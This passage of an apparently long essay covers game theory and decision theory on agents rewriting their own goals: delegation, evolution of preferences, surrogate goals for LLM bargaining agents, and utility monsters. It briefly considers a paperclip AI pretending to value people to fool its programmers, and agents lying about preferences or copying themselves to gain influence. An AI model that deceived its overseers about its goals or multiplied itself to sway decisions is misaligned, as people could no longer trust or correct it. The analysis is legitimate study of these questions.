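Now firm 1's owner hires a manager who values each unit of output at s, on top of the profit it brings. The manager chooses (1 + s − q₂)/2, while firm 2 responds as before. Solving the two equations gives

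q₁ = (1 + 2s)/3 and q₂ = (1 − s)/3

Firm 1's profit is then (1 + 2s)(1 − s)/9, which is highest when s = 1/4. Firm 2 produces less because the manager values output for its own sake, so firm 1 earns 1/8 instead of 1/9.

If both owners can hire such managers, each will choose s = 1/5, and both firms will earn less than they did without managers.

| Who values extra output | Outputs | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
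|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Firm 1 only | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| Both | 2/5 and 2/5 | 2/25 (0.080) | 2/25 (0.080) |

Neither owner can do better by firing his manager, because a plain profit maximiser whose rival has s = 1/5 earns only about 0.071. So an agent can have a good reason to change its goals, given what its rivals are doing, and still be worse off than if no agent had been able to change its goals.

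Firm 2 would have no reason to believe an owner who merely announced that he would make 1/2. If firm 2 made 1/4 in response, the owner could make 3/8 instead and earn 9/64, or about 0.141, so he would break his word, whereas the manager would still prefer to make 1/2 when the time comes.

Hiring the manager secretly would reduce the owner's earnings from 0.111 to about 0.095, because Firm 2 would keep producing 1/3 while the manager produced 11/24.

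The best change of goals also depends on whether rivals compete on quantity or price. Fershtman and Judd find that owners who compete on quantity reward managers by more than the profit their decisions add, while owners who compete on price reward them by less. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 1 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both firms maximize profit, each charges 2/3 and earns about 0.444. If each owner can choose a manager, both will pick one who acts as though every unit cost an extra 1/11. Both firms then charge 8/11 and earn about 0.463, so they benefit from the changed goals while their customers pay higher prices.

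*Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) also finds that when managers choose quantities one after another, delegation helps the late movers and hurts the early ones. With two firms and the original price rule, the first to choose earns 1/8 and the second 1/16 if nobody hires a special manager. When both owners can hire one, only the second has a reason to. Its profit rises to 1/12 and the first firm's falls to 1/18. Moving first is usually an advantage because the rival has to adapt, but if the second firm's manager is known to value output, the first firm has to adapt in advance.

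### Which preferences survive

An owner chooses a manager deliberately, but economists have also asked which preferences would spread if evolution selected them. In the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, preferences determine how agents behave, behaviour determines how many offspring they have, and their offspring inherit the preferences.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains that an unusual preference affects its holder in two ways when others can see it. It directly harms him, because he no longer responds to the other player's behaviour in the way that benefits him most. It may also change that behaviour in his favour. If others can't see the preference, it has only the first effect.

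Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) allowed for all possible preferences and varied how well agents could observe them. They found that when agents can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. In the example of the two firms, suppose all firms maximise profit, and a few newcomers arrive that are indifferent between all quantities. The newcomers can recognise each other, so they can produce 1/3 against ordinary firms and 1/4 against each other. They then earn 1/9 against ordinary firms, as ordinary firms do, but 1/8 against each other, so they spread. The owners with managers did badly because they could choose only how much to value output, which ruled out this kind of recognition.

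If preferences are hidden, a newcomer can't tell whom it is facing, and making 1/4 against an ordinary firm's 1/3 earns it only 0.104. Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, meaning that no one could have more offspring by changing only their own behaviour. *Smart Transformations* (2015) says the evolution of hidden preferences "leads to no new results", since studying the evolution of behaviour would give the same answers.

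For outcomes in which nobody randomises, these findings mostly hold when preferences are almost fully visible or almost fully hidden. The exception is that some inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are completely hidden can become unstable if there is even a tiny chance that others can see those preferences. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the analysis to separate populations that play different roles, such as buyers and sellers.

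Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, also in 2007, found that in almost every game, and for almost any type of distortion in a player's preferences, some degree of distortion benefits the player if others can see it. Evolution therefore won't produce a population of players who simply maximise their own payoffs. Which distortion helps depends on the game, however. A love of output raises a firm's profit when firms choose quantities but lowers it when they choose prices, so an agent that plays many different games needs a preference that does well on average.

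If visible preferences earn better treatment, agents also have a reason to fake them. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that mimics can undermine these results by signalling a preference for cooperation and then cheating anyone who cooperates with them. The paper therefore models the abilities to read and disguise preferences as evolving together with the preferences themselves.

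Miller and colleagues expect the same problem among machines. An agent would rather convince others that it has changed than change, so the others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The paperclip machine in their story considers pretending to value people instead of changing its goals, but decides that its programmers would probably catch it, though a somewhat more capable machine might decide differently.

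Hidden preferences can still matter if agents with similar preferences tend to meet each other. A cooperator who mostly meets cooperators does well even if nobody can see what he wants. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that when agents choose whom to deal with, selfish preferences and efficient ones can each fail to prevail.

These results support the claim that observability is crucial, but they don't directly predict how a rational machine would modify itself. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most copies, whereas a paperclip maximiser would refuse a widespread set of preferences if adopting it led to fewer paperclips.

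### A series of approved changes

An agent that changes its goals for good reasons may later change them again, and it will use its new goals to make that later decision. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To make the alliance binding, both adopt a utility function that weights the two products equally. They then unexpectedly meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

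Call the original paperclip function U₁, the shared function U₂ and the third machine's function U₃. The following numbers fit the story:

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by U₁ | Value by U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Alliance | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| War with the third machine | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Adopting U₃ | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 750 |

Joining the alliance raises the value under U₁ from 500 to 600, so the paperclip maximiser agrees. When the threat arrives, it is judging by U₂, under which giving in is worth 750 and war only 200. It therefore adopts U₃ and starts trying to rid the universe of paperclips. Each change was an improvement according to the utility function it had at the time, but the last one reversed its original goal.

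Theorem 16 doesn't protect the paperclip maximiser here, because the maximiser accepted some worse choices in return for an ally. If it had foreseen the third machine, it would have taken that risk into account before joining.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximiser should agree to U₂ only if U₂ includes a huge penalty for any later change that is worse by U₁. Faced with the threat, it would then compare 0 paperclips with 200 and refuse. A preprint of their paper extends the rule to later changes, so that U₃ would have to penalise changes that are worse by U₂. The agent would then change its goals only if the change was no worse by every utility function it had ever had.

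The thumbtack maximiser joined because its ally had really come to value thumbtacks. It will trust that ally less if this safeguard lets the original paperclip function veto later changes, especially if the veto makes it easy to drop thumbtacks again. Too many vetoes might also be bad by U₁'s standard, since they could rule out a later change that would produce more paperclips.

Partners also worry that a machine could plant a virus before adopting new goals, which would later restore the old ones. The machine wouldn't want to revert once it had the new goals, so the virus would have to work against its will. Miller and colleagues therefore expect machines to use resources searching themselves for such viruses. Changing goals becomes less attractive because of the resources this takes and because potential allies can't be sure that the search found everything.

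### Competition and convergence

Miller and colleagues also argue that strong competition could push very different agents towards nearly the same utility function. They assume that many agents compete for resources they need to survive, that a slight disadvantage is fatal, that all the agents have the same technology, and that the agents don't coordinate to limit the competition.

Suppose these agents meet in random pairs each day and can cooperate only if each sees that the other's utility function favours cooperation. Each agent devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing others and the rest to goals such as paperclips. If a higher p always brings more resources, an agent with a p of 0.50 will lose to one with 0.51, which will lose to one with 0.52. Unless the agents agree to stop, p approaches 1 and almost nothing is left of their original goals.

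Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a classroom example in which Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's food. He offers to free 70% of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Everyone who wants to live has to mutilate themselves slightly more than someone else, so the injuries escalate until survival is hardly better than death.

The conclusion follows from extreme assumptions, and Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility. The agents might agree on a limit for p, just as the citizens might agree on a limit to the mutilation. Observability would help them enforce it, although an agent could still exceed the limit where only one neighbour could see. Convergence might also weaken the competition that produced it, because agents that all shared a goal such as making paperclips would find it easier to coordinate. But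 if each agent came to value its own survival, they would remain rivals.

There may also be no single best utility function to converge on. Aggression helps an agent only while there are enough passive agents to exploit, which is why the $100 game settles at 60% demanders even though every agent in it faces the same pressure. The best function may also depend on where an agent is, and could differ between the area near a black hole and the empty space between galaxies. Miller and colleagues reply that one larger function might specify what to value in each place, but an agent might not store all of it.

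Competition may also make agents behave alike without giving them the same goals. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason to survive, gather resources and postpone making paperclips if that would produce the most paperclips in the end. If rivals respond only to its behaviour, it can act just like a machine that values survival for its own sake. For the two machines' goals to converge, rivals would have to detect the difference between them and treat the machines differently.

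Alliances instead encourage agents to take on part of each other's goals. When a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each adopt half of the other's goal, the total weight they place on paperclips stays the same. Miller and colleagues call this a conservation of preferences. In their story, most of the agents that end up ruling the universe care a little about both paperclips and human beings, although at first only one of them cared about either.

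### Committing without changing goals

Most of these agents want to be predictable in some particular situation, and changing their utility function is a drastic way to achieve that. Without changing its utility function, which counts only paperclips, the machine that deals with Alice could install a rule that rewards her if she plays Nice, make sure the rest of its code can't override the rule, and let her read it.

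Some utility function fits any policy, so one could describe this machine as having a new utility function that values following the rule. But adopting a rule and changing a goal have different effects in unforeseen situations. If a supplier later offers the machine paperclips to break an unrelated promise, it will accept if it has only the rule about Alice, but refuse if it hates breaking its word. The rule preserves more of the original goal, but it reassures only people whose situation it covers. An ally who will face many unforeseen situations therefore has a reason to want the goal itself to change.

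Some decision theorists think a rational agent would need neither the rule nor the new goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory says that an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in other people's predictions. If Alice can predict the machine accurately, it gets 7 paperclips if its procedure is to pay her and 0 otherwise. The machine therefore pays her without changing its goals.

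Causal decision theorists object that Alice has already played Nice by the time the machine has to pay. Paying can't affect her choice, so the machine would only lose 3 paperclips. They can agree that it is useful to be the kind of agent that pays, and that the machine should bind itself beforehand if it can. The dispute is over whether a rational agent would pay without having bound itself. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that decision theory probably matters for cases such as blackmail, but leave it aside.

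Both approaches still require observability, because Alice has to know the rule or predict the procedure. Neither would satisfy the gunman, who demands a different utility function and can check for it.

Programs that can read each other's code could make more elaborate commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who each submit a program to act for them. If the programs' default choices would clash, they can "renegotiate" and move to an outcome that is better for everyone. For example, two programs that both demanded $80 could detect that they would get nothing and split the money instead. However, a generous fallback might tempt players to demand more in the first place, because a clash would no longer leave them with nothing.

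In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for agreements that keep the players' incentives the same. They define a safe Pareto improvement as replacing a game with one that has the same strategic structure. Every outcome must be at least as good for every player as the one it replaces, and at least one must be better for someone.

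A version of Chicken illustrates this. Each player either dares or swerves, but player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never concede by choice, because swerving always gives him more. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their answers at the same time, and then do whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of answers.

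| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 must concede and player 1 must pay him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3 respectively. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of actually daring and a 7/12 chance of swerving, which is worth −2 to each.

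Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because this is a positive affine transformation, each player ranks the gambles he faces exactly as before and should write down whatever he would have done in the original game. The players are better off because they have replaced the outcomes themselves, unlike a machine that only adds a constant to the numbers in its memory. They don't have to agree on who would have backed down, since each may secretly expect to win and still prefer the new game.

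The method relies on binding agreements and assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. In this example, the players must also be able to pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such payments make safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. They also consider selling an outsider a contract that pays according to what the players write. With such a contract, safe improvements exist in nearly every game where one player's gain isn't always the other's loss.

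### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed a related idea in 2017, which does involve adding a goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of Bob, a businessman who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Bob's agent is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

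Like the green paperclips, the new goal directs an attack at something the original utility function doesn't value. But a surrogate goal doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Alice is just as likely to get what she wants and gives up no more to get it, so she has no reason to resist the change. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he offered to buy her off.

The agent has to give the surrogate the right weight. If it cared less about burned money than about the advertisements, Alice would go back to threatening the advertisements. Even with equal weights, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but this could backfire if she failed to notice the surrogate goal. She also has to believe that the agent cares about burned money.

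Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats. The researchers therefore first wrote instructions to make the models' default behaviour more varied and sensible.

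Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the message as the ordinary threat that someone would otherwise have made, then answers the rewritten message without access to the original. This procedure had the fewest side effects in other situations, such as when money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat.

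The experiments used old models, including a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers trained in April 2024, and the models could only give in or refuse. The experiments tested how the threatened agent responds, but not whether a real opponent would believe the agent had the new goal and switch to the harmless threat. In the three-step procedure, the part of the system that decides whether to give in receives no information about burned money. It uses its original goals to decide, and the translation makes the whole system behave as if it had a new goal.

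## Whether an agent would gain by becoming a utility monster

An agent may change its goals to get better treatment from a procedure rather than from a particular partner or rival. Suppose some authority divides steel among machines to maximise the sum of their utilities. A utility monster would receive nearly all of it, so a machine that needs steel for paperclips may seem to have a reason to become one.

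### Nozick's case and Parfit's reply

Nozick described the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a chapter on moral limits on the state. Suppose an apple gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and gives the monster 100. Utilitarianism then implies that the monster should have the apple, and every later apple too, as long as it gains more than others lose. Nozick found this unacceptable. He concluded that a state must not sacrifice some people for others, even if doing so would increase total pleasure.

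Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nobody can imagine such a monster. If billions of people were living on starvation rations, a small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve an enormous amount of misery. Keeping those resources could produce more total well-being only if the monster's life were millions of times as good as the best human life. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) quotes Parfit's comparison that the monster's life would have to be as far above ours as ours is above an oyster's. Parfit thought a case we can't imagine even dimly is only a weak objection to a theory.

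He did think a vast population could be another kind of monster. Even if its members' lives were barely worth living, their total welfare could be higher than that of a small, very happy population. Imagining such a population only requires adding more people, so we don't have to imagine a life better than anyone has known.

A utility monster does not have to be extremely well off, although Parfit's reply assumes that it does. The effect of extra resources on the sum of utilities depends on how much each person gains from them, not on how well off that person already is. Someone in agony could be a monster if each extra unit of resources relieved her more than it would help anyone else. She could start far below zero utility, though to take everything from billions of people she would still need an enormous gap between her worst and best states.

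Barta objects that even a possible utility monster is a problem for a theory meant to cover all cases, and that someone may eventually build one. The online essay *Humans are utility monsters* argues that most people already accept something similar. When a government plans a dam, nobody adds up the losses to all the squirrels in the valley. People who defend this by pointing to humans' greater intelligence and emotional complexity are prioritizing one kind of creature because of its greater capacities.

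Barta distinguishes five types of monster by how their gains change as they receive more. To illustrate them, suppose an ordinary person gains 10 units of utility per kilogram from the first food he eats, a little less from each further bit, and nothing after 10 kilograms.

| Type of monster | Its gain per kilogram | What the ordinary person gets under the sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Always 20 | Nothing |
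| Sub-optimal | Always 4 | 6 kg, however much food there is |
| Para-optimal | Falls towards 0 but never reaches it | Nearly 10 kg if there is enough food |
| Optimal | Starts at 20 and reaches 0 at 20 kg | 10 kg if there are 30 kg to share |
| Supra-optimal | Rises as it eats more | 10 kg, according to Barta |

The optimal monster seems harmless, since it resembles a tall person who needs more food than a short one. Barta tries to rule out the worst types by arguing that nobody can have a duty to supply infinite resources, and that a finite mind probably can't have infinite utility. But the universal monster in the table would take all the food even if there were only 100 kilograms. Barta concedes that someone could redefine the monster as a being that needs only the resources that exist.

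The supra-optimal monster may also be worse for other people than Barta suggests. They eat first if the food arrives a little at a time and nobody can take it back. But suppose the authority divides 1,000 kilograms at once, and the monster's utility is 0.05 times the square of the kilograms it eats. Giving the monster everything yields a total utility of 50,000. Giving the ordinary person his 10 kilograms first yields 50 for him and 49,005 for the monster, a total of 49,055, so an authority that maximizes total utility gives him nothing.

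### Monsters are relative to a rule

Whether a being is a utility monster depends on the rule for aggregating utility. Suppose Ana gets one unit of utility from each kilogram of food, Ben gets a thousandth of a unit, and there are 1,001 kilograms to divide. A rule that maximises the sum gives Ana everything. A rule that maximises the utility of whoever is worst off gives Ben 1,000 kilograms and Ana one, so each has a utility of 1. According to Barta, Nozick made a related complaint that demanding free-riders could exploit John Rawls's principle of giving the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

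Both rules require comparisons between people, but of different kinds. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes comparisons of levels, units and zeros. To maximise the sum, the authority has to know whether Ana gains more than Ben loses, which is a comparison of units. To help whoever is worst off, it has to know which of them is at the lower level.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions allow neither comparison, because each agent's zero and unit are arbitrary. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). John Harsanyi argued the opposite in 1955. He showed that a group acts as though it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if the group and each member satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and the group favours any change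 that benefits someone and harms nobody.

However, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. One group could count Ana's gains a thousand times as heavily as Ben's, and another could do the reverse. Both would satisfy the theorem, but they would disagree about whether Ana or Ben was the monster.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that the most widely studied ways of combining expected-utility preferences all amount to adding up utilities in a common unit, differing only in the unit. An agent that wants to become a utility monster therefore has to know how the authority chooses that unit.

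### When the authority adds up the numbers

Suppose agents A and B have to share 100 units of steel. Each has the utility function w ln x, where x is the amount of steel it gets, w is a positive number, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. If A gets x units, the authority maximises

w_A ln x + w_B ln(100 − x)

At the best division, an extra unit must add as much to the sum whichever agent gets it, so w_A / x = w_B / (100 − x). Solving for x gives

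x = 100 × w_A / (w_A + w_B)

If both weights are 1, each agent gets 50 units. If A raises its weight to 99, it gets 99 units and B gets one. A gains ln 99 − ln 50, or about 0.68, by its old function. B loses about 3.91 by its own function, so it has a strong reason to copy A. If B does, each gets 50 units again.

The agents could then keep raising their weights. Whatever weight B has, A gets more steel with a weight of 1,000 than with 99, and still more with a million. So no finite weight is best, just as no constant was best for the agent that could set its own utility reading.

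But multiplying a utility function by 99 doesn't change the preferences it represents. Nobody watching A's choices could tell it had made the edit, so the authority must have given it the extra 49 units because of something other than its preferences.

If the authority looks at the number stored in A's memory, A should make the edit, since it would get more steel and give up none of its goals. It is harder to see why an authority would use that number. A commenter on the online essay *Artificial Utility Monsters as Effective Altruism* argues that raising an agent's numbers gives nobody else a new reason to make sacrifices for it.

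The authority might instead ask the agents how much they want the steel. A could then announce a weight of 99 without editing anything.

If the authority measures welfare, such as pleasure, neither the edit nor the announcement should work. A would have to become able to feel more pleasure, which changes the agent itself rather than the scale on its utility function. Even then, A might not benefit if it only wanted to make paperclips. The authority would be giving it 99 units because it could turn them into pleasure, and might check that it did. A used to have 50 units for paperclips, so it would gain only if it could secretly divert more than 50 of the 99 to making them.

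Adding a constant to A's utility function wouldn't get it any more steel under the sum rule, because the total would rise by the same amount however the steel was divided. Under the rule that favours whoever is worst off, A could gain by subtracting a constant. If it lowered all its utilities by ln 9, or about 2.2, the authority would give it 90 units and B 10 to make their utilities equal.

### When everyone has the same scale

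An authority can remove the benefit of these edits by normalising each utility function, for example by setting the agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. A then gains nothing by multiplying its utilities by 99. One justification given in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) is that normalising stops agents from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens used the name "relative utilitarianism" in 1999 for adding up utilities normalised in this way. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses one normalised function to represent each class of equivalent utility functions.

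A can still gain by changing its preferences. Suppose A and B have to choose one of three options.

| Option | A's original utility | B's utility | Sum | A's new utility | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y wins at first. If A's utility for Y falls from 0.7 to 0.2, X wins instead, and A gains 0.3 by its original utility function.

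This edit does change what A will choose when it is alone. Suppose someone later offers it either Y for certain or an even chance of X and Z. Its new function assigns 0.5 to the gamble and only 0.2 to Y, so A takes the gamble. Its original function assigns 0.7 to Y, so A loses 0.2 by that standard. A still gains 0.1 overall if it faces one such choice for every group decision, but if it faces two, it loses 0.1 and should not have changed its preferences.

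A smaller change would be less risky. X wins as long as A's utility for Y is below 0.5, so A could lower it to 0.49. By its original utility function, A would then make a mistake only when the chance of X was between 49% and 70%, rather than between 20% and 70% if it lowered its utility for Y to 0.2.

A would do even better by lying. If A keeps its preferences but claims that Y is worth 0.2 to it, the group chooses X and A still refuses the bad gamble. A therefore has a reason to change its preferences only if the others can detect a lie, or if lying would harm A more than the bad choices it would later make with the changed preferences.

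Voters face the same temptation when they score each candidate between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins. Someone who wants to influence the result will often give a tolerable candidate 0 to help a favourite. Demski points out that if people couldn't lie about their scores, they would have an incentive to actually come to see every option as wonderful or terrible, and suggests that political outrage may work like this. He considers having such extreme preferences the closest an agent can get to being a utility monster under this voting rule.

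B can retaliate. If A values Y at 0.2 and B lowers its utility for X from 0.5 to 0, the totals are 1 for X and 1.2 for Y, so Y wins again. A can then lower its utility for Y to 0, which leaves X and Y tied. If the group tosses a coin, expected utility by the original functions is 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B. A is better off than it was with honest preferences, B is worse off, and the sum by their original functions falls from 1.7 to 1.6. In the steel example, by contrast, copying brought both agents back to where they started.

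Exaggerating can also backfire if A misjudges B. Suppose B actually values X at 0, Y at 0.6 and Z at 1. Under A's original utility function, Y wins with a total of 1.3. If A lowers its own value for Y to 0.2, Y's total falls to 0.8, and X and Z tie at 1. By A's original function, a coin toss between X and Z is worth 0.5, which is 0.2 less than Y.

Adding an option can also change the result, even if nobody would ever choose it. Suppose B has its first set of preferences and there is another option, W. A considers W as bad as Z, but B considers it so much worse that the distance from W to Z is four times the distance from Z to Y. On B's new scale from 0 to 1, Z rises to 0.8 and X to 0.9, while Y stays at 1. X now beats Y by 1.9 to 1.7. An agent that dreads one option therefore has less influence over the choice among the others. A could exploit this by proposing options that B dreads, and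 B could defend itself by ceasing to dread them.

### When the authority multiplies gains

John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950 for agents who are bargaining. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, where each gain is the difference between the agent's utility from the agreement, u, and its utility if they fail to agree, d:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

If A multiplies its utility function by 99, every such product becomes 99 times as large, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant has no effect either, because the constant cancels out of u_A − d_A.

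The shape of the function does matter. Suppose A and B divide a pie of size 1 and get nothing if they can't agree. B's utility is simply its share, while A's utility from a share x is xᵃ for some power a. Nash's rule maximises xᵃ × (1 − x). At the maximum, a/x = 1/(1 − x), so

x = a / (1 + a)

A gets half the pie if a is 1 but only a third if a is 1/2. When a is 1/2, A is averse to risk and values a certain quarter of the pie as much as a 50% chance of getting the whole pie and otherwise nothing.

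A cautious agent could therefore gain by becoming bolder. If A raises a from 1/2 to 1, its original utility increases from √(1/3) to √(1/2), a gain of 0.130. But suppose someone later offers it either 0.4 of another pie or a coin toss for all of it. It will now choose the coin toss, which by its original function has an expected utility √0.4 − 0.5, or 0.132, lower than the sure 0.4, enough to wipe out the gain.

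If the agents have to agree on a definite split, then by the formula A could also get three quarters of the pie by raising a to 3, and almost all of it by raising a far enough. This no longer holds if lotteries are allowed. With a at 3, A seeks risk, valuing half the pie at 1/8 and a coin toss for the whole pie at 1/2. B values the two equally, so Nash's rule selects the coin toss. A then gets half the pie on average, as it would have with a at 1. If A's original function valued pie in proportion to its size, A has gained nothing from the change.

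Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a more risk-averse bargainer gets less against any given opponent when no possible agreement involves risk. Their result covers Nash's rule and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have got. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, explain the result for Nash's rule using elasticity, the percentage by which an agent's utility rises when its share rises by 1%. An agent gets more than before if its new utility function has a higher elasticity at the old division. The utility function xᵃ has an elasticity of a.

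Rausser and Simon also show that the result is fragile, because it depends on how agents feel about very bad outcomes. An agent can become more averse to nearly every other risk and still get more. Suppose A values pie in proportion to its size up to a share of 0.4, and values any extra pie only a quarter as much. Against B, it gets exactly 0.4. If it instead valued pie in proportion up to 0.6, and any extra only a tenth as much, it would get 0.5. It would be more cautious about some gambles between large shares, but more willing to risk getting nothing. It would give up a certain 0.4 for a 67% chance of 0.6 and otherwise nothing, whereas before it needed an 89% chance.

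Risk aversion can help a bargainer when the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a player worse off than if the talks had failed. A more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept such an agreement. Osborne studies a bargaining game in which the players don't know each other's attitudes to risk, and finds that a player may want to seem more risk-averse than he is. An agent that made itself less risk-averse before every negotiation would sometimes end up worse off.

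Under Nash's rule, an agent also gets more if it cares less about failure. If A came to value a breakdown as much as 0.2 of the pie, the rule would maximise (x − 0.2) × (1 − x) and give A 0.6. Like the agent that demands $80, A would then have to prefer no deal to a bad one, even though its original function gives no deal a value of zero. An agent also gets more if it can make failure worse for others. Shulman and Bostrom say that weighting agents by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", and offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable however little power they have.

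### Defences against manufactured preferences

The authority could count only the preferences that agents had before they had anything to gain by changing them. A would then get 50 units of steel whatever weight it later gave itself, and the group would choose Y even if A came to hate it. This rule resembles Hibbard's proposal to score actions by the values people held beforehand. But the rule requires a reliable record of past preferences, and it would treat someone who had sincerely come to love music as if he still didn't care for it. A could also avoid the rule by building another agent with whatever preferences the authority favours, since a new agent has no earlier preferences.

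A milder rule would discount manufactured preferences without ignoring them, but the discount would have to be large. If the authority replaced each agent's weight with its square root, A's weight of 99 would count as about 9.95 and A would still get 91 units. In the choice between X, Y and Z, the authority would have to undo more than five sevenths of any change in A's utility for Y. Otherwise A could make X win by lowering that utility to 0.

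Another defence is to normalise by variance, which measures how widely an agent's utilities are spread. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2013 for rescaling each agent's utilities so that every agent has the same variance. An agent that makes its moderate preferences extreme usually increases its variance, so the authority scales its utilities down.

Fixing the variance works well against an agent that doesn't know how others will vote. Suppose each extra point the agent gives an option makes that option slightly more likely to win, by the same amount for every option. The agent's expected gain is then proportional to the covariance between its original function and the one the authority uses. With the variance fixed, this covariance is highest when the two functions are the same up to scale, so the agent should keep its original preferences.

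But A knows what B wants. If the three options are equally likely beforehand, and the authority rescales each agent's utilities to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, Y wins by 1.54 to 1.03 with A's original preferences. If A lowers its utility for Y to 0.2, X wins by 1.39 to 0.76. The same change that worked before works here because A can target the one option that would otherwise beat X.

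None of this stops an agent from gaining influence by copying itself. If A makes one copy and the authority counts both fully, the normalised totals are 2.5 for X and 2.4 for Y, so X wins although A's preferences haven't changed. Normalising by variance gives the same winner, by 2.07 to 1.86. In the steel example, A plus 98 copies would get 99 units between them, the same as if A had raised its weight to 99. To prevent this, the authority would have to give all the copies one share between them and decide how different two agents must be to count separately.

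Shulman and Bostrom mention other problems with methods that give every agent an equal say. A digital thermostat might get as much weight as a complex mind. The methods also leave out the emotions people usually consider when judging how strongly someone wants something. And powerful agents may refuse to cooperate on terms that give them no more influence than weak agents.

Demski thinks of utilitarianism as a coalition that all agents eventually join, and he notices a bad incentive to join late if the coalition simply averages its utility function with each newcomer's. Each newcomer then gets half the total weight. If ten agents join one by one, the last has a weight of 1/2 and each of the first two has 1/512.

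The coalition could instead average all its members' utility functions again each time someone joins, so that each of ten members would have a tenth of the weight. But this penalises agents that came to care about others early. Suppose A already gives B's original goal half the weight in its own utility function, while B still cares only about its own goal. Averaging the two functions gives A's original goal a weight of 1/4 and B's a weight of 3/4, so B becomes something like a utility monster by being selfish.

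Demski would like the rules to be fair to A as it was before it became altruistic, which would mean counting only A's original goal in the average. Another participant thinks A's lower weight is correct because, if A really cares about B's goal, A benefits when the coalition pursues that goal, so the coalition needs to do less for A. They agree that an agent that adopted others' goals only as a strategy should get credit for it, but disagree about whether an agent that now values those goals for their own sake should get the same credit.

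### Altruists who would make monsters

An agent that values total welfare has a different reason to become a utility monster. Suppose A is such an agent, and A and B each get welfare of w ln x from x units of steel, where w now measures their capacity for welfare rather than a number in memory. If w is 1 for both and each has 50 units, their total welfare is 7.8. If A redesigns itself so that its own w is 99, the total rises to 391 if they still divide the steel equally, and to 455 if A takes 99 of the 100 units.

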